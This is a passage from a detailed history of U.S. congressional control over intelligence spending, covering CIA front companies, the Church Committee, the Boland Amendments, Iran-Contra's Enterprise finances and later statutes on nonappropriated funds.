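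The GAO could not check the results. Snider, in *The Agency and the Hill* (2008), a history of the CIA's relations with Congress, places an early dispute over GAO audits between 1959 and 1962, but the GAO still did not audit the agency afterward. The CIA kept large sums in commercial banks it had chosen without competition, and without audits, no outsider reviewed whether the banks were profiting from balances that earned the government no interest. A company that covered its own costs was even harder to notice because it did not appear in the budget request.

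Congress heard about most of the money spent on covert projects in Chile, but only a quarter of the projects. Between 1963 and 1974 the 40 Committee, the White House group that approved covert operations, authorized 33 projects there. The CIA briefed members of Congress in some form on eight of them, and the briefings covered about $9.3 million of the more than $13 million spent. The unreported projects were much smaller on average, although one cost $1.2 million and paid for radio stations, newspapers and opposition candidates.

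Government lawyers nonetheless argued that Congress had approved covert action by paying for it. Houston had advised in September 1947 that the CIA needed Congress to approve both the function and the money before it began. By 1962 the Justice Department considered it enough that a few committee members knew the details and Congress as a whole knew such activities existed. The Church Committee doubted this. Courts accept an appropriation as approval only if Congress clearly knew what it was paying for, and Congress as a whole had never voted on the CIA's budget.

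### The Hughes-Ryan Amendment

After newspapers exposed the CIA's part in Chile, some members of Congress tried to ban such operations. In September 1974 the House voted 291 to 108 against a ban on CIA spending to undermine foreign governments. A few days later the Senate rejected a ban on illegal activities abroad. Several senators said they knew too little about covert action to decide whether to end it.

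In December Congress passed a milder measure, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, named after Senator Harold Hughes and Representative Leo Ryan. It barred the CIA from spending appropriated funds on foreign operations, other than those intended solely to gather intelligence, until the president found each one important to national security, a decision that became known as a covert action finding. The president also had to report each operation "in a timely fashion" to the six appropriate congressional committees. Hughes described the amendment as a temporary arrangement that would give Congress the information it needed to design a permanent one.

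The Hughes-Ryan amendment tried to restore two of the five assumptions, that the overseer can see how a body spends money and that it can hold the body to conditions. The CIA's 1949 Act let the agency spend sums it received "by appropriation or otherwise", but the amendment restricted only "funds appropriated". On a literal reading, the CIA could use a company's earnings from private customers to pay for an operation without a presidential finding. The amendment also covered only spending by the CIA or on its behalf, so another part of the government could carry out an operation without triggering it. A finding did not have to be in writing, and the president could report an operation after it had begun.

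In 1975 President Gerald Ford approved covert support for one faction in Angola's civil war and then military aid for two. By September the planned cost had reached $25 million, all of it from the CIA's Contingency Reserve. The administration notified the six committees each time. In November members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee told the CIA Director, William Colby, that they were concerned, and later that month Ford authorized another $7 million. Senator Dick Clark then sought a legal ban, and in January 1976 Congress passed an amendment to the defense appropriations bill prohibiting further covert military aid to Angola.

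The notices had told Congress what was happening but gave it no way to stop the operation. Congress was able to stop the military aid by refusing money because the operation depended on appropriated funds and Congress was willing to withhold them. An operation with its own income might have continued despite the same vote.

### The opinion of 3 February 1975

Control by funding assumes that the overseen body has no other source of money. The CIA had treated much of the money that its companies returned as a refund, which it could spend again. In an opinion of 3 February 1975, Houston's successor as General Counsel concluded that all money the companies returned was miscellaneous receipts and had to go to the Treasury.

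The Church Committee's final report describes this opinion in two incompatible ways. One passage says that, because of the opinion, profits from all the companies "may be reprogrammed into CIA operations". The next page says that profits and the proceeds from closing a company must go to the Treasury, and that the CIA cannot add them to the Contingency Reserve or spend them on operations.

The Treasury reading is almost certainly right. An earlier passage of the same report supports it, as does a once-secret Church Committee (1976) text that appears to be a draft of the published chapter. A CIA representative testified that any profit a company did not need would have to go to the Treasury and could not support other programs. The CIA was also planning to send the Treasury the proceeds of closing Air America, which the committee estimated at $20 million to $25 million. The odd passage also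 contradicts itself, because its next sentence begins with "Thus" and concludes that the companies do not provide "back door" funding, which would not follow if the CIA could redirect their profits. Most likely, someone left out a "not" or misunderstood the testimony cited for the sentence.

Even after the opinion, Houston's 1958 ruling let a company keep income for its own corporate purposes. The new rule applied once money came back to the CIA. How much a company could keep therefore depended on what counted as its own purposes. The insurance companies, likely to be the only profitable ones left, planned to set up several corporate shells that the CIA could adapt to new missions. The CIA would first have to amend the group's administrative plan, but the committee noted that it could do so quickly.

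The opinion was also only the agency's own interpretation of the law. One General Counsel had let the CIA reuse the money and the next had stopped it, so a later one could allow it again without a vote in Congress.

### What the Church Committee found

On 22 December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on American citizens on a large scale. On 27 January 1975 the Senate created the Church Committee, which reported 15 months later. The Ford administration promised to cooperate but controlled what the committee saw. According to the National Security Archive (2015), Church requested twenty special studies in March 1975, and White House officials marked eleven of them for refusal, including those on covert operations. The officials often supplied short abstracts instead of full documents. The committee's favorable findings therefore depend partly on what the CIA and the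 White House chose to release.

Several of the Church Committee's findings were favorable to the CIA. The committee concluded that headquarters officials had generally run the agency's companies with proper concern for the law, and that most of the companies' growth had come from the demands of presidents and their advisers. The CIA had cut the number of operating companies by about half since the mid-1960s. The committee decided that a free society could tolerate secret government businesses if Congress helped supervise them, and it did not recommend a ban.

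The committee cleared the CIA's airlines of drug trafficking, relying heavily on the 1972 inquiry by the CIA's own Inspector General. He gave the pilots "a clean bill of health" but was less confident about mechanics and baggage handlers, some of whom the airline had dismissed on suspicion of handling drugs. Laotian officials who had been in the drug trade told the CIA that traffickers did not need Air America because they had their own aircraft.

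The committee also concluded that the companies did not "presently" provide back-door funding for covert operations. That wording limited the conclusion to current practice, which is important given what the CIA had done with company proceeds before 1975. The committee cited the head of the CIA's Cover and Commercial Staff, who supervised the companies. He was well placed to know, but he was describing his own work, and there were no independent accounts to check his statements against.

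One of the committee's main criticisms was the lack of outside audits. The CIA's own auditors reviewed only the companies' finances because they generally had no access to operational information, and the agency had at times denied its Inspector General information about the companies. The committee also found that no statute limited the creation of new companies. The agency said it planned none, but it kept the ability to create large ones.

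The committee made five recommendations on the companies, two of which dealt most directly with money and information:

- Recommendation 50 was that the congressional intelligence committees require a report on all the companies at least once a year. It would describe what each company was for, give the results of the CIA's audits, and list every occasion on which the CIA had intervened with another agency on a company's behalf.
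- Recommendation 52 was that a statute require the CIA to send the Treasury any money that came back from a company because it was surplus or because the company had closed.

Recommendation 52 would have made the 1975 opinion binding, but its wording was ambiguous. It covered returned money "not needed for its operational purposes", where "its" could refer to either the company or the CIA. If it referred to the CIA, the agency could have kept the money by declaring a need for it.

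Recommendation 79 would have let the intelligence committees send GAO staff to audit any part of the intelligence agencies, with full access to their files.

### The intelligence committees and the 1980 Act

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. Both committees had larger staffs than the old subcommittees. The Senate also required Congress to authorize the intelligence agencies' spending each year, which the old Armed Services subcommittee had not done for the CIA. Control by funding assumes that the overseer can see spending, and the new committees were meant to make that true again. They also made it more likely that someone in Congress would be willing to cut spending, because the CIA was now a main responsibility for their members rather than a minor and awkward part of another job.

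By 1980, the Hughes-Ryan Amendment required the president to report covert operations to eight committees. The Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 reduced these to the two intelligence committees. In return, it required the heads of all agencies involved in intelligence to keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of their activities, including significant planned ones. The committees could also demand any information they needed, but they had no veto. In extraordinary circumstances, the president could limit advance notice to eight congressional leaders. If he gave no advance notice of a covert operation, he had to inform the committees in a timely fashion and explain why he had not told them beforehand.

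The duty to report under the 1980 Act applied regardless of the agency or the source of the money, which closed two of the gaps in Hughes-Ryan's reporting rules. But the requirement for a presidential finding still applied only to the CIA and to appropriated funds. An agency could therefore be required to tell Congress about a privately financed operation that the president had no statutory duty to approve.

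The 1980 Act included neither Recommendation 50 nor Recommendation 52. Recommendation 50 did not strictly need a statute, because the committees could use their right to information to demand a yearly report on the companies, and they could have received one in secret. Recommendation 52 did need a statute, and without one the rule that surplus money went to the Treasury still rested on the General Counsel's opinion. The question of GAO audits also remained open, and Snider records that it came up again in 1984 and 1987.

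### The warning about small projects

The Church Committee thought that better budget figures and regular reviews would prevent most misuse of company profits. It singled out the danger that, despite these measures, a president or Director could order a small, high-risk covert project and pay for it from profits, outside the regular appropriation.

The sums make the danger plausible. Three-quarters of the CIA's covert action projects at the time cost $100,000 a year or less. The insurance companies' net income of more than $1.5 million in 1974 would have paid for at least 15 projects of that size, so the CIA could have funded one even if Congress had cut its appropriation heavily. The 1975 opinion forbade such spending, but officials determined to hide a project would also have decided whether to follow the opinion and whether to tell Congress.

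The committee admitted that no law or regulation could be foolproof. It proposed that every CIA company report its operational activities to the new oversight committees, to reduce the risk that a president or Director could use company profits to avoid Congress. A decade later, the Iran-Contra network used company profits to avoid Congress on a larger scale, through companies that the CIA did not own.

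## Iran-Contra: paying for an operation Congress had refused to fund, 1982 to 1987

In the mid-1980s, officials on the staff of the National Security Council (NSC) kept a guerrilla war going in Nicaragua after Congress had stopped paying for it. They got money from foreign governments and private donors, and later from secret missile sales to Iran. Much of this money passed through a group of companies that its owners called the Enterprise, which took in almost $48 million in two years.

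The guerrillas, known as the Contras, were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. In a covert action finding of December 1981, President Ronald Reagan had authorized the CIA to support them. After the secret financing came to light in 1986, the House and Senate set up select committees, which investigated together. U.S. Congress' *Report of the Congressional Committees Investigating the Iran-Contra Affair* (1988) contains the majority's findings and a detailed account of the money. All six House Republicans on the committees and two of the five Republican senators dissented. In *Minority Report*, Cheney, Broomfield and colleagues conceded that Reagan and his staff had made mistakes but denied that there had been a constitutional crisis.

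### What the Boland Amendments prohibited

Congress restricted money for the Contras through the Boland Amendments to spending laws. The amendments were named after Representative Edward Boland, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee.

| In force | Whose money | What Congress restricted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1982 to December 1983 (Boland I) | "funds provided in this Act" to the CIA or the Defense Department | Military equipment, training, advice or other support "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua" or of provoking fighting between Nicaragua and Honduras |
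| December 1983 to October 1984 | Government spending on the Contras | Anything above $24 million |
| October 1984 to December 1985 (Boland II) | Funds "available to" the CIA, the Defense Department or "any other agency or entity of the United States involved in intelligence activities" | Spending with the purpose or effect of supporting, "directly or indirectly, military or paramilitary operations in Nicaragua" by anyone |
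| December 1985 to October 1986 (Boland III) | As in Boland II | As in Boland II, except that agencies could supply communications equipment, training in its use, and intelligence information and advice |

The 1982 ban covered only money meant for overthrowing the Sandinistas, so the administration could keep paying the Contras as long as it claimed another aim. Reagan publicly denied wanting to overthrow the Sandinistas, although that was the Contras' only aim. In 1983 the House voted to extend the restriction to every agency involved in intelligence, but the Senate refused. The two houses compromised on the $24 million cap, which Cheney and colleagues say was enough for about half a year.

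In April 1984 the press reported that the CIA had mined Nicaraguan harbors, and in October Congress passed the strictest version of the Boland Amendment. It banned spending that had the purpose or effect of supporting military operations in Nicaragua, and it applied to agencies beyond the CIA and the Defense Department. But it did not name the NSC, it restricted only funds "available to" the bodies it covered, and it carried no criminal penalty.

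The CIA had looked for a way around Congress even before the cap. In the summer of 1983 it feared that Congress might refuse money for the following year, so it asked the Defense Department for free military equipment, which it could have given to the Contras after their funding ended. The plan failed because the Defense Department wanted to be paid.

### Gifts from governments and private donors

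In February 1984 Robert McFarlane, the National Security Adviser, warned Reagan that the Contra program would have to shrink by May or June unless it got new money. In May the Saudi ambassador, Prince Bandar bin Sultan, agreed to give the Contras $1 million a month. McFarlane later told Bandar the Contras needed more, and in February 1985 the Saudis promised another $24 million. With that promise, one foreign donor had replaced the full amount that Congress had allowed under the 1983 cap and then withdrawn.

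Lieutenant Colonel Oliver North, a Marine officer who ran the Contra effort from the National Security Council staff, steered the early contributions to Miami accounts controlled by Adolfo Calero, a Contra leader. Calero spent $11.3 million of this money on arms from the Enterprise, which belonged to Richard Secord, a retired Air Force general, and his business partner, Albert Hakim. North disliked how Calero was spending the donations, so from July 1985 he had new ones sent straight to the Enterprise, mostly to a company called Lake Resources. This gave North, a White House official, control over how they were spent.

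The Enterprise received about $3.9 million in such gifts. A government that the committees identified only as "Country 3" gave $2 million. *The Iran-Contra Affair*, a history from the Levin Center, which studies legislative oversight, lists Saudi Arabia, Taiwan and Israel among the governments that McFarlane and North approached. About $1.8 million came through two private fundraisers, Carl Channell and Richard Miller, and the businessman Joseph Coors gave $65,000. Channell later pleaded guilty to a charge over using a tax-exempt organization to raise money for weapons. Cheney and colleagues defended the donors as patriotic but worried that a sizable part of their money never reached the Contras.

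The largest single gift to the Enterprise, $10 million from Brunei, went missing. In December 1985 Congress made clear that the State Department could ask foreign governments for humanitarian aid to the Contras. By May 1986 Secretary of State George Shultz thought this would be easier than asking a hostile House for money. He ruled out countries that received American aid, and his department settled on oil-rich Brunei. Elliott Abrams, an assistant secretary of state, met a Bruneian official in London in August under the name "Mr. Kenilworth" and secured the money.

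North had given Abrams the number of the Lake Resources account, which paid for weapons, and let him believe that it belonged to the Contras. But North or his secretary had swapped two digits, so Brunei's $10 million went into the account of a Swiss shipping businessman, who moved it into a certificate of deposit at another bank. For months nobody in Washington knew where it was. Brunei eventually got the $10 million back, but the interest was still frozen when the committees reported.

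### Marking up missiles for Iran

Meanwhile, Reagan was trying to free Americans whom an Iranian-backed group had taken hostage in Lebanon. In 1985 he let Israel sell American missiles to Iran, and in early 1986 the United States began selling them itself, using the Enterprise as its intermediary. The Enterprise collected the buyer's money first, paid the CIA for the missiles, delivered them and kept the difference. North helped set prices high enough to leave a surplus for the Contras.

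In February 1986, for example, Adnan Khashoggi, who was financing the Iranian side's middleman, paid $10 million for 1,000 TOW antitank missiles. The Enterprise paid the CIA $3.7 million for them, spent about $800,000 on transport and related costs, and kept the remaining $5.5 million.

| Transaction | Enterprise received ($ million) | Paid to the CIA ($ million) | Surplus after other costs ($ million) |
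|---|---|---|---|
| November 1985, HAWK antiaircraft missiles from Israel | about 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| February 1986, TOW missiles | 10.0 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| May to August 1986, HAWK parts, and TOWs to restock Israel | 16.7 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
| October 1986, TOW missiles | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Total | 31.3 | 12.2 | 16.1 |

The first surplus arose by accident, when Iran rejected the HAWK missiles within days. According to Secord, the Israelis told North he could use the leftover money as he wished. North testified that he got the idea of sending profits to the Contras from the middleman, Manucher Ghorbanifar, in a London hotel bathroom in late January 1986. But according to an Israeli chronology, North had already described such a plan on 6 December 1985. Cheney and colleagues preferred North's version because he, unlike the Israelis, had given his account under oath.

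### The Enterprise's accounts

Hakim's Swiss financial manager, Willard Zucker, kept the Enterprise's books. The committees used his ledgers and bank records to reconstruct two years of its finances.

| | Item | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Money in | Arms sales to Iran and payments from Israel | 31.3 |
| | Arms sold to the Contras | 11.3 |
| | Gifts | 3.9 |
| | Arms sold to the CIA | 1.2 |
| | Interest and other income | 0.3 |
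| | Total | 48.0 |
| Money spent | Central America | 16.5 |
| | The Iran arms sales | 15.2 |
| | Projects elsewhere | 3.1 |
| | Other | 1.0 |
| | Total | 35.8 |
| Surplus | Commissions for Secord, Hakim and an associate | 4.4 |
| | Their business ventures and personal use | 2.2 |
| | A fund for North's family | 0.2 |
| | Reserves | 4.2 |
| | Cash left in the companies | 1.2 |
| | Total | 12.2 |

More than half of the $16.5 million for Central America paid for arms that the Contras themselves had bought through Calero. Another $5.9 million went to buy and run a small air force that dropped supplies to them.

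To work out how much of the missile money reached the Contras, the committees compared the Enterprise's spending on them with its funds from other sources. The Enterprise held about $1 million when the first Iran money arrived in November 1985, and it later received $2.4 million in donations for the Contras. It spent $7.2 million on them over the following year, so the remaining $3.8 million must have come from the missile sales. Cheney and colleagues accepted this figure as a maximum.

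So the Contras got less than a quarter of the $16.1 million surplus. John Poindexter, who had succeeded McFarlane as National Security Adviser and approved the transfers, believed they were getting all of it.

Nobody outside the Enterprise checked what its owners charged. Hakim agreed with a questioner's suggestion that he simply negotiated his profit with himself. Secord said that the commissions were 20% of the cost of the arms, but the ledgers showed an average of about 38%. On one shipment of arms that cost $222,003, the partners took $345,000. They also paid themselves $861,327 on a final shipment that never reached the Contras. They resold it at a loss of $1 million.

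The money also created a conflict of interest for North. The Enterprise paid about $16,000 for a security system at his home after press reports that a terrorist had threatened him. He later wrote back-dated letters to hide that the system was a gift. Hakim set aside $200,000 for North's family, though the committees found no sign that the family received any of it.

By the end of 1986, about $7.8 million remained in Switzerland, including $2.2 million held for individuals. The abridged report also counts $4.5 million in physical assets, such as aircraft, boats, warehouses and a 6,250-foot runway. The Swiss authorities froze the money at the Justice Department's request. North said all of it should go to the Contras, while Hakim said he was owed a substantial share.

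### A permanent organization outside the budget

North testified that William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, wanted a permanent overseas organization, not just a temporary way to supply the Contras. North said that it would carry out covert operations with its own income, "independent of appropriated monies", and that officials could take it "off the shelf" when they needed it.

In February 1986 Hakim had a chart of this organization drawn on a computer. One company at a time would collect all incoming money, and the partners would discard that company if it attracted attention. It would pass the money to treasury companies for South America, the Middle East and Africa, which would pay operating companies for particular jobs. Reserves would keep the system going between operations. Hakim recalled Secord saying, supposedly as a joke, that if they did well the president might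 send them to Angola, where Congress had cut off covert military aid ten years earlier.

The partners fully built the Central American part and had begun work elsewhere. At North's request, the Enterprise spent $743,409 on buying and running a ship for covert operations, $100,000 on radios for a foreign political party, and $30,150 on the expenses of drug enforcement agents who were trying to free hostages. In 1976 the Church Committee had warned that company profits could pay for such small projects. One $2 million reserve was available for future operations. If Hakim died, control of it would pass to Secord and then to North.

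North expected Congress to resume aid to the Contras, which it did in October 1986, and he planned to use the Enterprise for other operations after that, so Congress could not have ended the arrangement by restoring the aid.

Casey's part in the plan is less certain. He died in May 1987 before the committees could question him, and two senior CIA officials said he would not have considered such a scheme. Cheney and colleagues pointed out that the claim about Casey rested on North's word alone, and that North had also said the plan never took effect. Whoever had the idea, the ledgers and Hakim's chart show that the companies and reserves existed.

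The Enterprise was much less self-sufficient than the plan required. Without the Iran sales and their costs, it would have taken in about $16.7 million and spent about $20.6 million, a shortfall of $3.9 million before the partners took any money. Its surplus came from selling missiles that the Defense Department had bought with appropriated money. Like the CIA's airline, which had Air Force contracts, the Enterprise escaped Congress's control but still depended largely on what Congress had funded.

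### Why Congress missed it

Budget reviews could not reveal an operation for which no one had requested money from Congress, so Congress had to rely on the reporting rules. The majority on the congressional Iran-Contra committees concluded that officials had broken the Intelligence Oversight Act of 1980 by hiding the Contra operation. Reagan's directives also required a written presidential finding for any covert action abroad, and none covered the NSC staff's work for the Contras.

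Journalists found the operation before Congress did. In August 1985 the *New York Times* reported that North was raising money for the Contras and advising them. On 5 September McFarlane wrote to the House Intelligence Committee of his "deep personal conviction" that nobody on the NSC staff had violated the letter or spirit of the Boland Amendment. He then met Representative Lee Hamilton, who had succeeded Boland as chairman. Hamilton asked about North's role in several ways, and McFarlane denied it each time. Hamilton told him, "I for one am willing to take you at your word," and the committee dropped the matter.

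Hamilton had no independent figures to check the answers against. The Saudi government had sent its money to private accounts, and the Enterprise's records were in Switzerland. North told Congress in 1986 that he was not raising money or giving military advice.

On 5 October 1986 Sandinista soldiers shot down one of the Enterprise's supply planes and captured an American crewman, Eugene Hasenfus. Abrams told the House Intelligence Committee that the government had nothing to do with the flight. Two CIA officials sitting beside him knew otherwise and did not correct him. On 3 November a Lebanese magazine, *Ash-Shiraa*, revealed the arms sales to Iran.

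The Enterprise had paid Southern Air Transport, an airline that the CIA had sold in 1973, about $3.1 million to fly and maintain aircraft for the Contra and Iran operations. Shultz noticed that the airline's name had come up in both, and on 22 November he told Attorney General Edwin Meese that the two might be connected. That day, Meese's staff found proof in a memorandum from North's files, which proposed spending $12 million of the missile money on the Contras. North and his secretary were already shredding and altering documents. Meese announced the discovery at a press conference on 25 November.

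The dissenters thought the existing oversight rules were good enough. Raul (1987), in *Declassification of Report/House Minority*, quotes a draft of their report that he reviewed at the White House. In it, they argued that the rules ensured Congress would eventually learn of any operation and could then punish a president politically. Congress did find out, and Reagan's approval ratings fell sharply, but this happened two years after it had passed the ban, and because of a crashed plane and a magazine in Beirut.

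### The case that government may spend only appropriated money

Several witnesses argued that the Boland Amendment restricted only appropriated funds, so officials could spend donated money on the Contras. The majority thought the amendment did apply, but it also made a constitutional argument that would hold even if Congress had never passed it:

1. The government may pay for its activities only with money that Congress has appropriated, and gifts to it count as miscellaneous receipts.
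2. A private company counts as part of the government if officials had it set up for government purposes and direct its spending.
3. The Enterprise met this test. Secord and Hakim created Lake Resources at North's request, North was responsible for nearly all its income, and he told them what to buy.
4. Spending the Enterprise's money on the Contras without an appropriation therefore violated the Constitution.

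For the second step, the majority drew on *Motor Coach Industries v. Dole*, a 1984 appeals court decision about when a nominally private body, such as a trust, is really federal. According to Raul, a draft of the majority's chapter also relied on the ban on augmentation.

The argument depends on who controls the money. The majority accepted that a president may urge other countries to give directly to the Contras. On that view, the early Saudi gifts were lawful as long as Calero decided how to spend them, but the prohibition covered later donations once North took control of them in July 1985.

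Administration officials had received legal advice on only part of this. Shultz told a meeting, probably in June 1984, that raising money abroad might be an "impeachable offense", a view he attributed to Reagan's chief of staff, James Baker. Casey disagreed and went to Attorney General William French Smith, but asked him only whether the United States could urge Nicaragua's neighbors to help. Smith reportedly said it could. (The committees' report dates Shultz's remark to June 1985, but Smith had left office by then.) Nobody asked the Justice Department whether officials could put donated money in a company they controlled and spend it themselves.

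The majority's strongest point was that if the first step of its argument were wrong, a president could raise private or foreign money for an army, a weapons program or a domestic policy that Congress had refused to fund. Reagan himself said in October 1987 that a president "cannot spend a nickel" without Congress.

### The case for the president's freedom to act

Cheney and colleagues started from the president's powers:

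1. The Constitution makes the president the country's "sole organ" for dealing with foreign governments, in the words of a 1936 Supreme Court decision, *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.*
2. Congress cannot use its control over salaries and other spending to stop what it has no power to forbid directly.
3. Asking foreign governments to help the Contras, and sharing information with the Contras, are forms of diplomatic communication.
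4. If the Boland Amendment prohibited officials from doing these things, that part of it was unconstitutional.

The draft that Raul summarized supports the second step by citing *Brown v. Califano*, a 1980 appeals court decision about school desegregation funding. Congress had barred a federal department from using its appropriations to impose busing. The court held that the department could still recommend lawsuits that might lead to busing, because the ban would otherwise be unconstitutional.

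The conclusion protects much less than what North did, because it covers talking to governments and asking them for money, but not buying aircraft or directing supply flights. Even according to the draft, Congress could cut off all aid to the Contras except information-sharing and diplomatic communication. The dissenters also allowed that Congress could perhaps have prohibited some of North's military advice and his detailed coordination of the flights.

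To defend those activities, they argued that Congress had not prohibited them. They read "agency or entity involved in intelligence activities" as a technical term for a known list of bodies. Reagan's 1981 executive order listing the members of the intelligence community left out the NSC. In 1983 Boland himself had described the NSC as a body that receives intelligence. The intelligence committees had no authority over the NSC's budget. The president's Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House body, had also concluded that the amendment did not apply.

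This is a serious argument about the text, but it assumes that the NSC staff kept to its usual work. By 1985 North was running a covert operation that the CIA had run before the ban. McFarlane testified that he had believed the amendment covered the NSC, though the council's former lawyer remembered their discussion differently. Cheney and colleagues denied that their reading would let a president move a banned operation to, say, the Department of Agriculture, because only the NSC serves as the president's foreign policy staff. But an exception limited to the NSC staff was still enough to keep this war going.

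The minority's best reply to the majority was that an amendment to a spending law restricts only federal money, and the operation used almost none. The entire NSC appropriation was $4 million to $5 million a year, and at most a fraction of a few salaries went toward helping the Contras. Congress had wanted to stop American funding, and that funding had stopped. This is a strong reading of the Boland Amendment, but it does not answer the first step of the majority's argument, which applies to any money the government spends.

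The majority had a good answer to the claim about presidential power. In the Steel Seizure case of 1952, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. The dissenters accepted that the Iran-Contra disputes mostly fell into this category, though they said a president keeps some powers even then. But the administration had never told Congress it considered the amendments unconstitutional and had repeatedly promised to obey them, so Congress had no reason to defend or rewrite them. Cheney and his fellow dissenters agreed that Reagan should have confronted Congress openly in 1984.

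### Whose money the missile profits were

If the profits from the Iran arms sales belonged to the United States, they were funds "available to" the CIA, and spending them on the Contras violated even a narrow reading of the Boland Amendment. The majority argued that the profits did belong to the United States. The missiles were government property, and the memorandum on which Reagan approved the sales in January 1986 described the intermediary as the CIA's agent. An agent who collects money for an owner has to hand it over. North admitted that the whole surplus would have gone to the Treasury if his superiors had wanted it to.

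Cheney and colleagues called ownership of the surplus a close question and objected that the word "diversion" assumed the answer. Poindexter said he had thought of it as private or foreign money. The sales give this view some support, since the Enterprise paid the CIA for the missiles before delivering them, as an ordinary dealer might. But the majority had the better case. Unlike a dealer, the Enterprise risked none of its own money, and officials controlled both what it paid and what it charged. Meese, Reagan's attorney general, had also taken the majority's position in a formal request to Switzerland in December 1986.

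Poindexter testified that he approved the diversion without telling Reagan, so that the president could truthfully deny knowing about it. The committees found no evidence that Reagan knew. If Poindexter's account is true, neither Congress nor the president decided how this money was spent.

### What the prosecutions settled

Lawrence Walsh, the independent counsel in charge of prosecutions, objected when Congress gave North and Poindexter limited immunity so that they would testify. John Nields, the House committee's chief counsel, later defended the choice, saying that the damage to the political system mattered more than the criminal cases. Juries convicted both men of misconduct that included making false statements, falsifying and destroying documents, and helping to obstruct Congress. According to the Levin Center, an appeals court then vacated the convictions because the immunized testimony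 had probably influenced other witnesses at the trials.

The courts based these rulings on the right against self-incrimination. They did not decide whether the Boland Amendment covered the NSC, whether the missile profits belonged to the United States, or whether officials may spend donated money through a company they control. Congress later passed statutes that addressed parts of the problem.

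## Laws on money Congress did not appropriate, 1985 to 1996

Between 1985 and 1991 Congress wrote general rules for the money intelligence agencies could spend, whatever its source. The rules, now section 3094 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, cover nonappropriated funds, meaning money available to a US agency from sources other than an appropriation. Congress also let the Pentagon run companies as cover for spying, under stricter terms than the CIA's companies had faced.

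These laws cover most money that American officials control, but they do not clearly cover money that a foreign government spends at an American official's request. They also did not stop one agency from quietly saving up billions of dollars from its own appropriations.

### Section 3094, clause by clause

| Clause | Law since | Money it covers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | December 1985 | Appropriated funds available to an intelligence agency | The agency may spend them on an activity only if Congress specifically authorized them for it, with some exceptions |
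| (b) | December 1985 | Any funds available to an intelligence agency | Nobody may make them available for an activity for which Congress denied funds |
| (c) | August 1991 | Funds appropriated for, or "otherwise available to", any part of the government | Nobody may spend them on covert action, or direct others to, without a covert action finding |
| (d) | August 1991 | Nonappropriated funds available to an intelligence agency | The agency may spend them only on activities it reports to Congress under agreed procedures |

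Clause (a) normally requires Congress to authorize money for an activity and then appropriate it. The CIA may also draw on its Contingency Reserve if it notifies the intelligence and appropriations committees. An agency may move money from one authorized activity to another of higher priority, again with notice. In 1985 an agency also had to show that the need was unforeseen. Since 2010 the test has been much easier, and the move need only meet an emergent need, improve effectiveness or increase efficiency. Agencies may still pay one another for goods and services.

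Under clause (d), the intelligence committees agree on procedures with the Director of National Intelligence or the Secretary of Defense, and Congress does not have to approve each use of outside money. The procedures list the types of activity that outside money may pay for and the circumstances in which an agency must report an activity before spending the money.

### Why the 1985 clause did not stop the diversion

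Clause (b) already covered more than appropriations, and it became law before Oliver North sent the Contras any profits from the 1986 missile sales. *Intelligence Oversight* (Conner 1993), a history of the 1991 reforms, links the 1985 law directly to Congress's efforts to restrict covert funding of the Contras.

The clause took effect on 4 December 1985. About a week earlier, John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, had learned that a CIA-owned airline had carried a shipment for the Iran operation, and he had demanded a presidential finding. Reagan signed one on 5 December, approving the shipments after the fact and directing the CIA not to inform Congress. On 6 December, according to the Israeli chronology, North described his plan to give profits from the missile sales to the Contras.

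The wording allowed the same arguments as the Boland Amendment's. Clause (b) applies to an "intelligence agency", which the law defines as any government body involved in intelligence, so officials could still deny that the NSC was one. The clause also covers only funds "available to" such an agency, so they could still call the missile profits private or foreign money.

Better wording would have settled those arguments but would probably not have stopped the diversion. The clause carried no penalty and required no report or audit. Congress could not enforce a ban on spending money it did not know existed, and in 1986 the officials who knew about the profits were hiding them.

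### What "otherwise available" means

Clauses (c) and (d) come from the U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Authorization Act, Fiscal Year 1991* (1991). It also repealed the Hughes-Ryan Amendment, which had required a finding only for the CIA and only for appropriated funds. Reagan had extended the requirement to other agencies by executive order in 1981, but a president can change such an order without Congress's approval.

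The fullest explanation of clause (c) is in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence Oversight Act of 1988* (1988), a report on an earlier bill with almost identical wording. The committee meant the clause to cover nonappropriated money from any source if a government body controlled it, and gave three examples:

- money that third parties provide;
- money that third parties still hold, if the United States has authority to direct how they spend it;
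- money that intelligence activities produce, such as the earnings of proprietaries.

It is enough that the government body can direct the spending, even if it does not receive the money itself. This is close to the test the Iran-Contra majority used in its constitutional argument, but because the test is now in a statute, it no longer depends on a disputed reading of the Appropriations Clause.

The Senate passed the 1988 bill 71 to 19, but the House never considered it. Congress later enacted nearly the same words, so the report is good evidence of what they mean, though a court would not have to follow it.

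Section 3093 of the U.S. Code, *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, requires the president to approve a covert action in a written finding. In an emergency, the president has 48 hours to put the finding in writing. A finding cannot approve something that has already happened, and it must name every government body that will pay for the operation or take a significant part in it. It also cannot authorize a violation of any statute, so a president cannot use a finding to override a ban like the Boland Amendment.

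The rule on when the president must tell Congress of a finding is weaker and changed little from the 1980 Act. A president who gives no advance notice still only has to inform the committees "in a timely fashion". In a December 1986 opinion, the Justice Department had interpreted that phrase as leaving the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over timing.

The 1988 bill would have set a 48-hour limit. Reagan's administration opposed it, and the House did not have the votes to override a veto. In October 1989 President George H. W. Bush promised notice within "a few days" but reserved a constitutional right to wait longer. Congress accepted the promise and kept the old phrase in the 1991 Act.

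### The fight over gifts from other governments

Money that the United States never controlled was harder to regulate. In July 1987 the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the administration to identify any country it expected to fund or join a covert action. The committee's 1988 bill required only that a finding state whether a third party would be involved, not which one.

In 1989 Congress passed a foreign aid bill that would have barred officials, under Section 582, from using the bill's funds to solicit money from foreign governments or private persons for any military or foreign policy objective "contrary to United States law". Bush vetoed it on 19 November. Bush (1989) argued that a president may speak freely with foreign governments and encourage them to act, and that the section's vague wording would make diplomats afraid to do so. He also objected to the bill's funding for a United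 Nations population programme.

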